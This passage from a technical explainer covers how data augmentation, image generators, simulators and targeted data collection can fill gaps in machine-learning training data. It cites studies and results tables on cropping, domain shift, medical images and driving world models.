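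The label yᵢ in the formula doesn't change, so the method assumes that the altered picture has the same correct answer as the original. A yellow tint is safe if the till only has to tell lemons from tomatoes. If it also had to grade bananas by ripeness, the tint could make a banana labelled "unripe" look ripe. Sometimes engineers know how the label should change. For example, if they mirror a picture of a road, they can reverse the steering angle in its label.

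In the two-feature model, augmentation can fix the model or make it worse, depending on whether this assumption holds. When x₂ always equals x₁, the data satisfy y = 4x₁ and training picks the weights (2, 2). Suppose the engineers believe that x₂ is irrelevant, so they replace it with random numbers and keep the labels. The only weights that fit are now (4, 0). If the true rule is y = 4x₁, this fixes the model. But if the true rule is y = x₁ + 3x₂, the correct value at (1, 0) is 1, and the model now predicts 4 instead of 2. The training error is zero in both cases. Augmentation adds the engineers' beliefs to the data, and they can't use the original data to check whether those beliefs are correct.

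### When the label survives for some classes only

The most common augmentation for photographs is the random resized crop, which cuts out a random part of the picture and enlarges it. The standard setting can keep as little as 8 percent of the image. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with many minimum crop sizes. As the minimum fell from 100 to 8 percent, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on the class "academic gown" fell from 62 to 40 percent.

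In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) found that 12.3 percent of ImageNet classes had lower accuracy with random crops than with a fixed central crop. The harm can carry over to new tasks. When Balestriero and colleagues froze their networks and trained only a new final layer to recognise 10,000 species, random cropping in the original training cut accuracy on one species from 70 to 30 percent.

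Balestriero and colleagues traced the problem to the assumption that cropping a picture leaves its label correct. Trained networks could recognise some classes from 8 percent of the picture, while for others the necessary information began to disappear when about half was gone. The same crop can therefore leave the label correct for one class and wrong for another. When the researchers stopped cropping the classes that suffered, accuracy on those classes still fell just as before.

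Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, explain why cropping training images can lower accuracy on some classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network learns to call wheels cars, and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls even if nobody crops the wheel photographs. The remedy is to crop the car photographs less. The researchers looked for classes that the network wrongly predicted more often as cropping became stronger. For each of these classes, they chose the crop setting that gave the fewest false positives and false negatives combined.

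| Cropping policy | Accuracy, all classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (at least 8% of the image) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class (at least 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for the classes that suffer | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that the network predicts too often | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

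The last policy recovered nearly half of what the affected classes had lost relative to mild cropping, and it reduced overall performance by only 0.1 points. Leaving the affected classes uncropped lowered performance on them by 11 points.

Much of the reported harm is an artefact of ImageNet's labels. The data set has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and stronger cropping mainly changes which of the two the network predicts. When Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks with labels that allow several correct answers per picture, the 50 classes with the largest drops lost about 1 point on average instead of 5. Balestriero and colleagues had reported a fall from 68 to 46 percent for the class "barn spider", but it did best with the strongest cropping. Even the smaller figures may be somewhat high, because the baseline for each class is whichever setting happened to work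 best, so chance variation counts as harm.

Augmentation still does some real harm, such as making networks confuse bath towels with pillows. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' mistakes class by class, which takes less effort than collecting data. Researchers still adjust augmentation by class. *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) uses different methods of making extra examples depending on how many real ones each type of migraine has.

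### Randomising only the misleading features

Crops and flips may not vary the features that differ between the training data and a new place. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing transformations by asking whether each feature helps to predict the label and whether it differs between domains. A domain is a source of data, such as one camera, hospital or microphone. For cameras that photograph wildlife, the answers might look like this:

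| | Similar at every camera | Differs between cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the species | The animal's shape and markings | The habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| Doesn't help | The direction the animal faces | The particular trees in the background |

When a model is trained to identify animals in photos from different cameras, a targeted augmentation randomises only the particular trees in the background and keeps the type of habitat. A horizontal flip changes the direction the animal faces, which already varies at every camera. Methods that try to remove every difference between cameras also discard information about the habitat, which can be the best clue when the animal is blurred or half hidden.

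The paper analyses a linear model in which the correct answer depends on the animal and a few habitat properties. Each camera also has many irrelevant background properties. The training data contains unlimited photographs from each of D cameras, and p properties, both habitat and irrelevant, differ between cameras. Let E₀ be the extra error, compared with the best possible model, from ignoring all p properties. The expected extra error on new cameras is then as follows.

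| Augmentation | Extra error on new cameras |
|---|---|
| None, or generic changes such as flips | At least E₀(1 − D/p), if D is less than p |
| Randomise everything that differs between cameras | E₀, however many cameras there are |
| Targeted | Shrinks roughly as (log D)/D, once D is large compared with the number of habitat properties |

Suppose there are 200 cameras, 5 habitat properties and 500 irrelevant ones, and each property varies ten times as much between cameras as within one. The paper's formulas then give an extra error of at least 60 percent of E₀ without augmentation, and at most about 6 percent of E₀ with targeted augmentation.

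Without augmentation, even unlimited photographs don't help the model, because each camera contributes only one background. With 200 backgrounds and 505 properties, some combinations of irrelevant properties will match the habitat by chance, and the model learns to rely on them. Generic augmentation did help in simulations with only 5,000 photographs in total, because it stopped the model from memorising individual pictures.

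For real wildlife photographs, the targeted transformation works in four steps:

1. Take a photograph of an animal, say an elephant, together with an outline of the animal.
2. Find the training cameras that have also photographed elephants.
3. Pick a background at random from those cameras.
4. Paste the elephant onto it and keep the label "elephant".

The second step roughly preserves the habitat, so an elephant from one Kenyan savanna can be placed in an image from another savanna camera but not in one from a Guatemalan forest.

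For tumour slides, the researchers varied the colours of the two dyes that laboratories use, because each hospital's staining looks slightly different. For bird calls, they pasted each call onto other recordings from the same region and imitated different microphone settings. They tested every model on cameras, hospitals or microphones absent from training. (Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species.)

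| Task | Measure | Best competing method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | Macro F1 | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Tumour slides | Accuracy | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Bird calls | Macro F1 | 31.8% | 37.8% |

A further experiment suggests that engineers don't need to sort the features perfectly. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera, regardless of habitat, scored 34.7 percent, compared with 30.2 percent without augmentation. Preserving the habitat added only 1.8 points more. Randomising the habitat is a serious mistake in the linear theory, but it still beat every competing method on the wildlife photographs. Preserving the region mattered more for bird calls, where it added 4.1 points.

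These results are from 2023, and even then the gains were smaller for a model with broader training. When Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, targeted augmentation raised the wildlife score from 43.5 to 45.5 percent and accuracy on tumour slides from 96.0 to 97.1 percent. Even without targeted augmentation, CLIP did better than the smaller networks that used it. Broad pretraining apparently supplied much of the missing variation, although CLIP's much larger size may also have helped.

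Designing such a transformation requires someone who knows about staining or habitats. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to automate the design. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The heights of the waves, called amplitudes, carry much of an image's style, while their positions carry most of its layout. The method mixes in amplitudes from an image taken in the new domain, most strongly at the frequencies that most affect the model's loss. It then blends in some of that image's pixels to restore detail.

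D-GAP scored 36.8 percent on the wildlife photographs, 96.4 percent on the tumour slides and 40.7 percent on the bird calls. On the slides, the improvement over hand-designed augmentation overstates what D-GAP adds, because the same training procedure reached 91.4 percent with no augmentation. The method also needs unlabelled images from the new domain, so it can't prepare a model for a hospital that hasn't sent any slides. The choice of what to blend matters a lot too, since blending pixels without amplitudes lowered accuracy on the slides from 91.4 to 69.8 percent.

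### How far the benefit reaches

Augmenting data with one variation might also help a neural network handle others, because the network uses the same features under many conditions. In a linear model, augmentation protects only against the variations its designers chose, as critics often object, so it is useless for gaps that nobody thought of.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested how transforming training pictures affects a network's performance on corruptions, which are changes such as noise, blur and fog that leave the object recognisable. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine simple transformations, then tested the networks on 15 corruptions. Transformations that move or warp the picture helped with motion blur, even though motion blur wasn't one of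 the nine, while colour changes didn't help. This form of augmentation sometimes overlays shifted copies of a picture, and the result looks like blur.

To measure such similarities, the researchers represented each transformation t by f(t), the average change it makes to the embeddings of a set of images. The distance between an augmentation and a corruption is then

d = minₐ ‖ f(a) − f̄ ‖,

where a runs over 100,000 random samples of the augmentation and f̄ is the average of f over samples of the corruption. Taking the minimum means that one close sample is enough. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6, so augmentations that came closer to a corruption generally protected better against it.

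The minimum works better than an average because networks need only a few similar examples. When the researchers trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Engineers can therefore include many kinds of transformation without losing much on any one.

Next, the researchers tested well-known augmentation methods on corruptions unlike those in the standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs. They made 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 that differed most from ImageNet-C's, matching the difficulty of the two sets for a network trained with only basic augmentation.

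| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (overlaid combinations of simple changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian's improvement shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. AugMix, a broader method, kept more than half of its improvement, as did AugMix combined with DeepAugment, which alters images inside another network. The combination used different training settings, so its comparison with the basic network is only approximate. The combination reduced the error by 31 points on one new corruption but by only about 2 on another.

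Mintun and colleagues suggest holding back some types of corruption for a final test, just as one holds back part of a data set. Otherwise, engineers may choose an augmentation because it happens to resemble their benchmark. Researchers have partly adopted this suggestion. For example, *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports results on both the original and the dissimilar corruptions.

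Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the standard test's blur, noise and compression artefacts are no longer novel to models trained on large collections of web images, because those collections already contain them. They designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny photographs or covering it with stickers.

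A large network pretrained on web images recognised 99.8 percent of the undistorted pictures, which the researchers had sorted into 16 broad classes. It averaged 57 percent across the six distortions and scored only 25 percent on the stickers. After further training on other pictures with the same distortions, its average rose to 88 percent. So the distorted pictures contained enough information to recognise them, and the network had lacked experience with the distortions. The researchers did this extra training only to check that the test was solvable, and they warn against training on it to improve a score.

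LAION-C also gives evidence against the objection. Li and colleagues compared 58 vision models with 19 people who saw each picture for two and a half seconds. The best models matched or beat the best people overall, although people did better on the strongest version of one distortion. The models had probably never seen anything like these distortions, so some of what they learned from ordinary variety probably carried over. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports a similar general benefit on a smaller scale. Every tested augmentation that produced at least some images close to the originals improved overall robustness to a mix of corruptions, deliberate attacks and domain changes.

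Recent robotics results fit the same pattern. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026), researchers used trial and error in simulation to train two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They augmented only the images used to estimate how well the robot was doing. Shifting those images by a few pixels helped when they later moved the camera. Success rose from 45.7 to 57.7 percent for one model and from 39.4 to 58.8 percent for the other. Shifting an image changes the framing in a similar way to moving the camera, though it doesn't show the scene from a new position.

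Combining two transformations helped less than using either one alone. Averaged over all the unfamiliar conditions, the first model succeeded 73.9 percent of the time without augmentation, 78.9 percent with shifts, 81.7 percent with random overlays on the image and 75.9 percent with both. Mintun and colleagues found that a broad mixture does little harm, but their mixture gave each picture one kind of corruption or the other. The robot study applied both changes to the same image, which may have distorted it too much.

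The objection is therefore overstated, but it is a good guide to where the large gains are. Augmentation helps most with conditions that resemble the transformed images, even if engineers call them by different names. Using a broad variety of transformations gives a smaller and less predictable benefit under other conditions. An engineer who knows that a condition is missing should imitate it as closely as possible, then check the result on a few real examples.

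Simple transformations, such as shifting or recolouring pixels, can't imitate every kind of variation. They can't turn a picture of a clock's front into one of its back. In 2018, Liu and colleagues approached this problem by altering embeddings instead of pictures. They used a network that had learned from other objects how an embedding changes as an object turns. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares hand-written transformations of traffic-sign images with learned ones, which can look more like real weather. But learned transformations, such as Hashemi and colleagues' day-to-night editing, need real examples of the variation they add.

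## Can generated and simulated data supply variation that was never recorded?

The supermarket can tint its photographs of fruit yellow, but it can't add plastic bags to them by tinting. An image generator might be able to add the bags, because companies train such generators on billions of captioned pictures from the web, many of which show things in plastic bags.

One objection is that a generator can't supply variation it never learned. In the two-feature model, where x₂ always equals x₁ in the training data, a generator fitted only to that data will produce more examples with equal features, and the weights won't change. A generator that has also learned from other data might produce the kind of input the model needs, such as (1, 0). But that input still needs a label, and, as with augmentation, a wrong label can make the model worse.

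An example can fill a gap only if both its input and its label draw on information from outside the original data set. That information can come from pictures other people collected, unlabelled images of the new condition, or physics programmed into a simulator.

### Four ways to choose what to generate

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. A text description can steer each step, so the simplest way to fill a gap is to describe the missing picture, such as "a lemon in a clear plastic bag", and use the class named in the description as the label. *DIAGen* (Lingenberg, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write the descriptions from a template with places for an adjective, a location, the weather and the time of day. The generator learned each class from two, four or eight real photographs. A classifier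 trained on the real and generated pictures was up to 10.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the real photographs with flips, crops and similar changes. On photographs of objects in unusual places, such as a bicycle at the bottom of the sea, the advantage was only about 3 points.

To limit wrong labels, they trained a classifier on the real photographs, scored how well each generated picture matched its class, and used high-scoring pictures more often. But a classifier trained on two photographs of a chair may well give a low score to a good picture of a chair in space.

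Engineers can also edit real photographs with a program that adds noise and then removes it while following a new description. More noise allows a larger change but makes the object more likely to turn into something else. In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023) redrew each training image in the style of the other training domains, relying on descriptions such as "a cat in painting style" to keep the label correct. *SafeFix* (2025) starts from slices on which a model fails, generates variants that preserve the relevant attributes, and uses a vision-language model to reject those with the wrong content. It can't repair a failure involving an attribute missing from its list.

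Some differences are hard to put into words. Wang, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Gap Embeddings for Generative Dataset Augmentation*, get the direction from a few example images instead. Their method, DoGE, subtracts the average CLIP embedding of the training images from that of the new images. The result, Δ, is the same difference that can be used to name a shift, but here a generator G draws it:

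new image = G(z + cΔ + ε).

The embedding z comes from a training photograph, c sets the strength of the edit, and ε is a small amount of random noise that adds variety. The new image keeps the photograph's label. In one example, setting c to 2 put two pairs of glasses on a face.

In the main test, the training data had 1,000 men with glasses and 1,000 women without, so glasses were a spurious feature. The researchers also had 20 photographs each of men without glasses and women with them. They computed Δ separately for men and women, using ten images from each side, because a single average can hide missing combinations. They then tested classifiers only on the rare combinations.

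| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Common combinations only | 38.0% |
| With copies of the rare photographs | 53.8% |
| With randomly transformed copies of the rare photographs | 62.4% |
| With images from DA-Fusion, an earlier generative method | 59.7% |
| With images from DoGE | 67.2% |

DoGE did best, with a 29-point gain, but forty real photographs and standard transformations produced a 24-point gain without a generator.

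DoGE also leaves a generated image out of a training step if the classifier assigns it to the wrong class with a probability above 0.9. This check can exclude correct images, because a classifier that has learned to associate glasses with men will confidently misclassify a woman in glasses. The image can return at a later step, once the classifier has improved. On another task, in which DoGE turned photographs into paintings, the check raised accuracy from 40.3 to 41.3 percent.

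The model in training can also help choose what to generate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GenDataAgent*, use a loop:

1. Train the classifier on real images, and save it at three points.
2. Find the real images for which it gives the correct class the lowest probability.
3. Have a language model slightly rewrite their captions, and generate new images from the results.
4. For each class, discard the generated images for which the effect of each pixel on the class score changed least between the three saved versions.
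5. Train on the remaining images together with the real ones, and return to step 2.

Step 4 is based on the idea that as a classifier learns a class, its response to a realistic image changes more than its response to an irrelevant one. On six data sets, a ResNet-50 trained with the loop was 0.8 to 3.6 points more accurate than one trained on real images alone, and 0.4 to 2.0 points more accurate than one trained with a similar method that had no feedback. The loop starts from difficult images in the training data, so it can add to a region that has few images, but it has nothing to start from in a region that has none.

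### Generators trained only on the classifier's own data

The objection should be strongest when the generator has no outside data. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, tested this case with four kinds of generator, four classifier designs and six data sets. They added up to eight generated images for each real one, and accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

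Their analysis puts a limit on how far a classifier's error can lie above the lowest error possible for its design. Apart from constant factors and several terms that are hard to measure, the limit contains

2α/(1 + α) · d + √(log(1/δ) / ((1 + α)n)).

Here n is the number of real images and α is the number of generated images per real one. The distance d between the real and generated distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. Adding generated images shrinks the second term but increases the first. With δ = 0.05, adding 10,000 generated images to 10,000 real ones lowers the second term from 0.017 to 0.012, so a distance of 0.005 would be enough to cancel the benefit.

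The limit is too loose to predict actual accuracy, but the experiments mostly matched the trend it implies. On five of the six data sets, generators tended to help less when their output differed more from the real data, as estimated from the classifiers' errors. On the two CIFAR data sets, the most accurate classifier gained the least, as one would expect if it had less room to improve.

Ordinary transformations of the real images produced most of the largest gains. This comparison matters because Kua and Song kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so adding images of any kind also added training steps. Those extra steps may account for some of the apparent benefit of generated images.

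Even so, a generator can help without outside data by presenting the same information in a form that is easier to learn from, much as crops and flips do. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025), Kua and Song found that images from diffusion models trained without outside data helped on three data sets, but less than the same number of real images would have. In *Using Synthetic Images to Augment Small Medical Image Datasets* (2025), however, generated brain scans brought no benefit, and adding many of them sometimes made performance worse.

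### Medical images for under-represented groups

Hospitals often have many images but few diagnoses to go with them. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on labelled images and, for two of their three tasks, also on unlabelled images from several places. They could then generate images showing a given diagnosis and, in some tests, resembling those from a given hospital or from patients of a given sex. When they specified hospital or sex, they generated the same number of images for each hospital or each sex and kept each disease as common as in the real data. They then trained diagnostic models on the real and generated images together.

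The table shows relative changes from the baseline, in each case on images from a source that had supplied no labelled training data.

| Images | Tested on | Diagnostic performance | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node slides | A new hospital | Accuracy up 48.5% | Not applicable |
| Chest X-rays | Another X-ray collection | Average AUROC up 5.2% | Down 44.6% |
| Skin photographs, at most 100 from the rarer sex | Patients in Australia | Sensitivity to high-risk conditions up 63.5% | 7.5 times smaller |

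The first figure overstates the generator's contribution, because the best model for slides also used random colour changes. It was only 3.2 percent more accurate than a model that used colour changes without generated images. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result that varying the dye colours removes much of the difference between hospitals.

Diagnosis improved much more for skin photographs than for X-rays, but the skin generator's training data included unlabelled photographs of the new population, from Australia. The X-ray generator had no images from the second collection. Training a generator on unlabelled photographs is realistic, since photographs cost much less than expert diagnoses, but somebody must first have taken them in the new place.

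Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may draw a rare combination of disease and patient incorrectly, which would teach the diagnostic model to make confident mistakes. They recommend using generated images alongside further data collection and testing on real images from outside the main source. Another precaution is to train on generated X-rays first and then only on real ones. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* compares this strategy with mixing the two. The researchers also filtered out generated X-rays that didn't match the request.

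More recent X-ray results also show smaller differences between groups. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.013 or 0.014 for two models trained on synthetic data, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real data. The difference can shrink because a model performs worse on the group it used to do best on, so these figures are useful only alongside each group's score.

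### What a generator brings from the web

Generators such as Stable Diffusion, which produces images from text, are trained on far more images than most classifiers. Hemati and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate over five million images for several standard tests in which a classifier is trained on all but one domain and then tested on the one left out. In one of these tests, PACS, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

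| Training images | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 85.5% | 66.5% | 40.9% |
| With images generated in the styles of the training domains | 88.5% | 68.2% | 43.1% |
| With images generated in the style of the test domain too | 89.5% | 70.8% | 44.8% |

The generated sets for DomainNet had over four million images, which limited the researchers to one training run with default settings, so the DomainNet results are less certain. On PACS, generating new images within each training domain had already raised accuracy to 87.5 percent, so crossing between domains may account for only a third of the three-point gain in the second row.

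The result in the last row draws on knowledge from outside the classifier's training data. The classifier had no sketches to learn from, but Stable Diffusion had presumably trained on many. When the researchers added a description of the test domain, the generated images included more near-duplicates of real test images. This is a sensible way to build a better classifier for sketches, but the result is poor evidence of how the classifier would handle a condition that was also new to the generator.

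If the useful information comes from the generator's training pictures, engineers could instead train on those pictures directly. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LAION-2B, the two billion captioned web images that the generator was trained on. They generated pictures for five recognition tasks, and searched LAION-2B for real pictures whose captions or embeddings matched the class names. From each set, they kept the 30 percent of pictures that best matched their class according to CLIP. They then trained a CLIP network further on one set or the other. The results for recognising types of aircraft were as follows.

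| Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated images | 68.7% |
| 500,000 generated images | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved real images | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved real images | 82.7% |

Retrieved images did as well as generated ones or better on all five tasks. Adding generated images to the retrieved aircraft images lowered accuracy. The data processing inequality is a theorem that processing data can't add information to it, so Stable Diffusion's images contain no information about aircraft that wasn't already in LAION-2B or the prompts. The theorem doesn't explain why the generated images were so much worse.

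To find out, the researchers added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This preserved much of the content but introduced the generator's artefacts, such as blurred edges. Any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft, whereas it took a good deal to lower accuracy on ImageNet classes. But even heavily treated photographs were better training data than pictures generated from scratch, so artefacts were only part of the problem. The generated aircraft often had the wrong content. A real Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but many of the generated ones did not. Such a picture is mislabelled, and a filter that checks only for a general resemblance to an A320 will probably accept it.

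Artefacts can also become spurious features. If the supermarket generates its bagged lemons but photographs all its other fruit, the model can learn that slightly blurred edges mean "lemon". Generating bagged versions of every fruit would break that link.

The results are from 2024, and newer generators produce more accurate images. Geng and colleagues could test only generators whose training data was public, and they point out that retrieval is impossible when that data is private. Retrieval can also fail when the collection has few suitable images. They cite an earlier study in which medical images from an adapted Stable Diffusion were more useful than those retrieved from LAION.

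Generation has most to offer when nobody has taken the picture that's needed, because retrieval can't find it. The web may have no photograph of a bagged quince under a yellow lamp, but it has many of quinces, plastic bags and yellow lamps. A generator that combines them correctly adds an image that no search would return. Geng and colleagues suggest concentrating on such missing combinations. Generators may not be able to draw them, however, since the small ones that Sethi and colleagues tested combined some familiar properties very badly.

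Even a broadly trained generator has gaps. *Exploring the Equivalence* reports that when a general-purpose generator was given text descriptions of biological images, its results looked very different from the real ones. Wang, Chung and colleagues expect DoGE to struggle with medical X-rays for the same reason. Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026), in *Vision*, argue that generators tend to amplify biases in their training data, so engineers should correct known imbalances before generating more. Real examples of the missing condition are therefore valuable even when there are too few to train on, because engineers can compare the generated images with them.

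### Simulators and domain randomisation

A simulator can add information that isn't in any photograph, because its programmers wrote down rules of geometry, light and motion. Its labels are also correct by construction. For example, if the program places a cup 40 centimetres from a robot, it already knows the distance. But simulated images look different from real ones, and a model may rely on features that only the simulated ones have.

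Domain randomisation deals with this by varying the simulated scenes so much that the real world might look to the model like "just another variation", as Tobin, Fong and colleagues put it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network to locate objects using simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, even when they were among clutter or partly hidden, and a robot used it to grasp them.

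A small calculation shows why the textures don't need to be realistic. Suppose the correct answer depends only on an object's shape, s, and the model predicts w₁s + w₂t, where t describes its texture. If t is random, independent of s, and has mean 0 and variance σ², the average squared error is

(w₁ − 1)² E[s²] + w₂²σ².

If every simulated object has the same texture, t = 0, then σ² is 0 and w₂ can take any value without changing the error. Once textures vary, any weight on texture adds to the error, so training sets w₂ to 0 and the model ignores real textures too. A neural network isn't guaranteed to ignore textures far outside the simulated range, but the principle is the same as when an animal is pasted onto many backgrounds.

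Like augmentation in a linear model, randomisation protects only against what its designers vary, and it does harm if the randomised property matters. A simulator's rule for s may also be wrong, in which case the model will learn the wrong rule.

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea of randomising simulators to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 that designers should completely randomise the parts of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomise the parts that do. Small changes to friction, for example, allow for errors in measuring it without teaching the robot that friction is irrelevant. The 2017 paper applied randomisation to shape, using computer-generated objects to teach a robot to grasp new ones. Its success rate on real objects was similar to that of a project that also trained on real grasps.

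### Learned driving simulators

Recordings of human driving show the road only from where the human drove, so a model that drifts towards the kerb will soon reach positions that no recording contains. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes training a driving model in simulators where its own actions determine what happens next. One simulator shifts the viewpoint of recorded video, and the other is a world model, a generator that predicts how a scene will change after each action. The researchers then used the resulting driving model on real roads, and believe they were the first to do so after this kind of training.

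*DriveZero* (2026) reports a driving model that learned without imitating people. Its developers used recorded drives only to set up scenes and destinations, then trained the model in simulation with extensive domain randomisation and some imperfect output from a car's perception software. They installed it in a small fleet and demonstrated it in dense city traffic. The demonstration shows that simulated training can transfer to real cars, but it can't establish how often the model would fail in rare situations.

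Such transfers are still unusual. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), most driving models trained in simulators depend on inputs that no real car has, such as a perfect overhead map of the surroundings. Their steering and acceleration commands also fit the simulated car's behaviour rather than a real one's.

The American robotaxi company Waymo built its simulator, the Waymo World Model, on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a large and varied collection of videos (Waymo, 2026). The simulator can therefore draw on knowledge from outside driving. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a text prompt, rearrange other road users, or replay a real drive with different steering. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. The company says it can now explore situations its fleet never observed.

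So the objection fails for the elephant's appearance, which the simulator can take from other people's videos. It is stronger for lidar, the laser scans that Waymo's cars use to measure distance. Ordinary videos contain no lidar, so the simulator has to infer what a scan of an elephant would look like, and there are presumably few real scans to check it against. Another possible weakness is that Waymo's driving model, its simulator and the "critic" that evaluates the driving all use the same underlying AI, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). If that AI represents some hazard badly, the simulator could draw it wrongly and the critic could miss the mistake. Building the simulator on Genie 3 may reduce this risk, because Genie 3's knowledge comes from other data.

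Waymo's announcement shows what the simulator can generate, but gives no figure for how much the simulator has improved driving on real roads. A convincing simulation of a hazard also doesn't mean that the cars can handle it. Three months after Waymo published its simulation of a flooded street, it recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could fail to avoid standing water, as DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) reports.

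*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a driving model had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios after further training by trial and error in a world model. But the evaluation also took place in simulation, where a model can score well by exploiting mistakes in the simulated traffic or physics. A stronger test would be to train two versions of the driving model, one with generated scenes and one without, and compare them on real situations that neither the models nor the simulator had learned from.

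## Where should new real data be collected, and how much?

Suppose the supermarket can afford 300 new photographs. Staff could take them under different lamps, with different packaging or from different camera angles. Some of these would improve the till much more than others, so an equal split is probably not the best use of the photographs. Taking them all in the condition with the most errors can also be a mistake, because those errors may have a cause that more data won't remove, such as opaque bags. The engineers need to estimate how much each kind of photograph would help.

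### Factored scaling curves

Zha and colleagues get such an estimate for robot demonstrations by measuring how much the existing ones help. They start with a data set in which each demonstration changes one factor from a baseline, and then follow five steps:

1. Remove every demonstration that varies one factor, such as lighting, and train a model on the rest.
2. Put the lighting demonstrations back in a few equal steps, training a new model each time.
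3. Test each model under a range of conditions that none of the demonstrations contains.
4. Fit a curve to the success rates and extend it to predict the effect of new lighting demonstrations.
5. Repeat for the other factors.

The result is called a factored scaling curve, and it has the form

success = 1 − a(n + m)ᵇ,

where n is the number of lighting demonstrations and m is the number of all the others. The fit sets a, which is positive, and b, which is negative. The failure rate a(n + m)ᵇ therefore keeps falling as n grows, but more and more slowly. Four values of n were often enough for a reliable fit. If the budget is K new demonstrations, a factor's slope is the predicted rise in success from spending all K on it, divided by K. The simplest rule gives the whole budget to the factor with the steepest slope.

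The calculation for the supermarket might go like this, with invented numbers. The chain has 600 photographs: 300 at the baseline and 100 for each of three factors, so m is 500 for every curve. The till is 80 percent accurate on a varied test.

| Factor | Fitted b | Accuracy without its 100 photographs | Predicted accuracy with 300 more | Average gain per 100 new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
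| Lighting | −2 | 71.2% | 91.1% | 3.7 points |
| Packaging | −1 | 76.0% | 86.7% | 2.2 points |
| Camera angle | −0.25 | 79.1% | 81.9% | 0.6 points |

Lighting has the steepest slope, so it would get all 300 photographs. A more cautious rule is to divide them in proportion to the slopes, which gives about 170 to lighting, 100 to packaging and 30 to camera angle.

The lighting curve flattens as it rises. The first 100 new lighting photographs would add 5.3 points, but the third 100 would add only 2.4, less than the 2.9 from the first 100 packaging photographs. It would therefore make sense to collect the photographs in batches and fit the curves again after each batch, as Zha and colleagues suggest for large budgets. If a lighting photograph cost three times as much as a packaging one, the money for 300 packaging photographs would buy only 100 lighting photographs, and the predicted gain would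 be 5.3 points instead of 6.7.

Zha and colleagues compared their method with three others on five simulated robot tasks, including inserting a peg and pulling a cube with a tool. To save effort, they drew one curve for each pair of factors and gave the whole budget to the best pair. The table shows average success after retraining.

| How the budget was spent | 20 new demonstrations | 100 new demonstrations |
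|---|---|---|
| On the pair with the steepest curve | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Equally on all factors | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| On the factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| By Re-Mix, an earlier method for weighting data | 45.0% | 47.2% |

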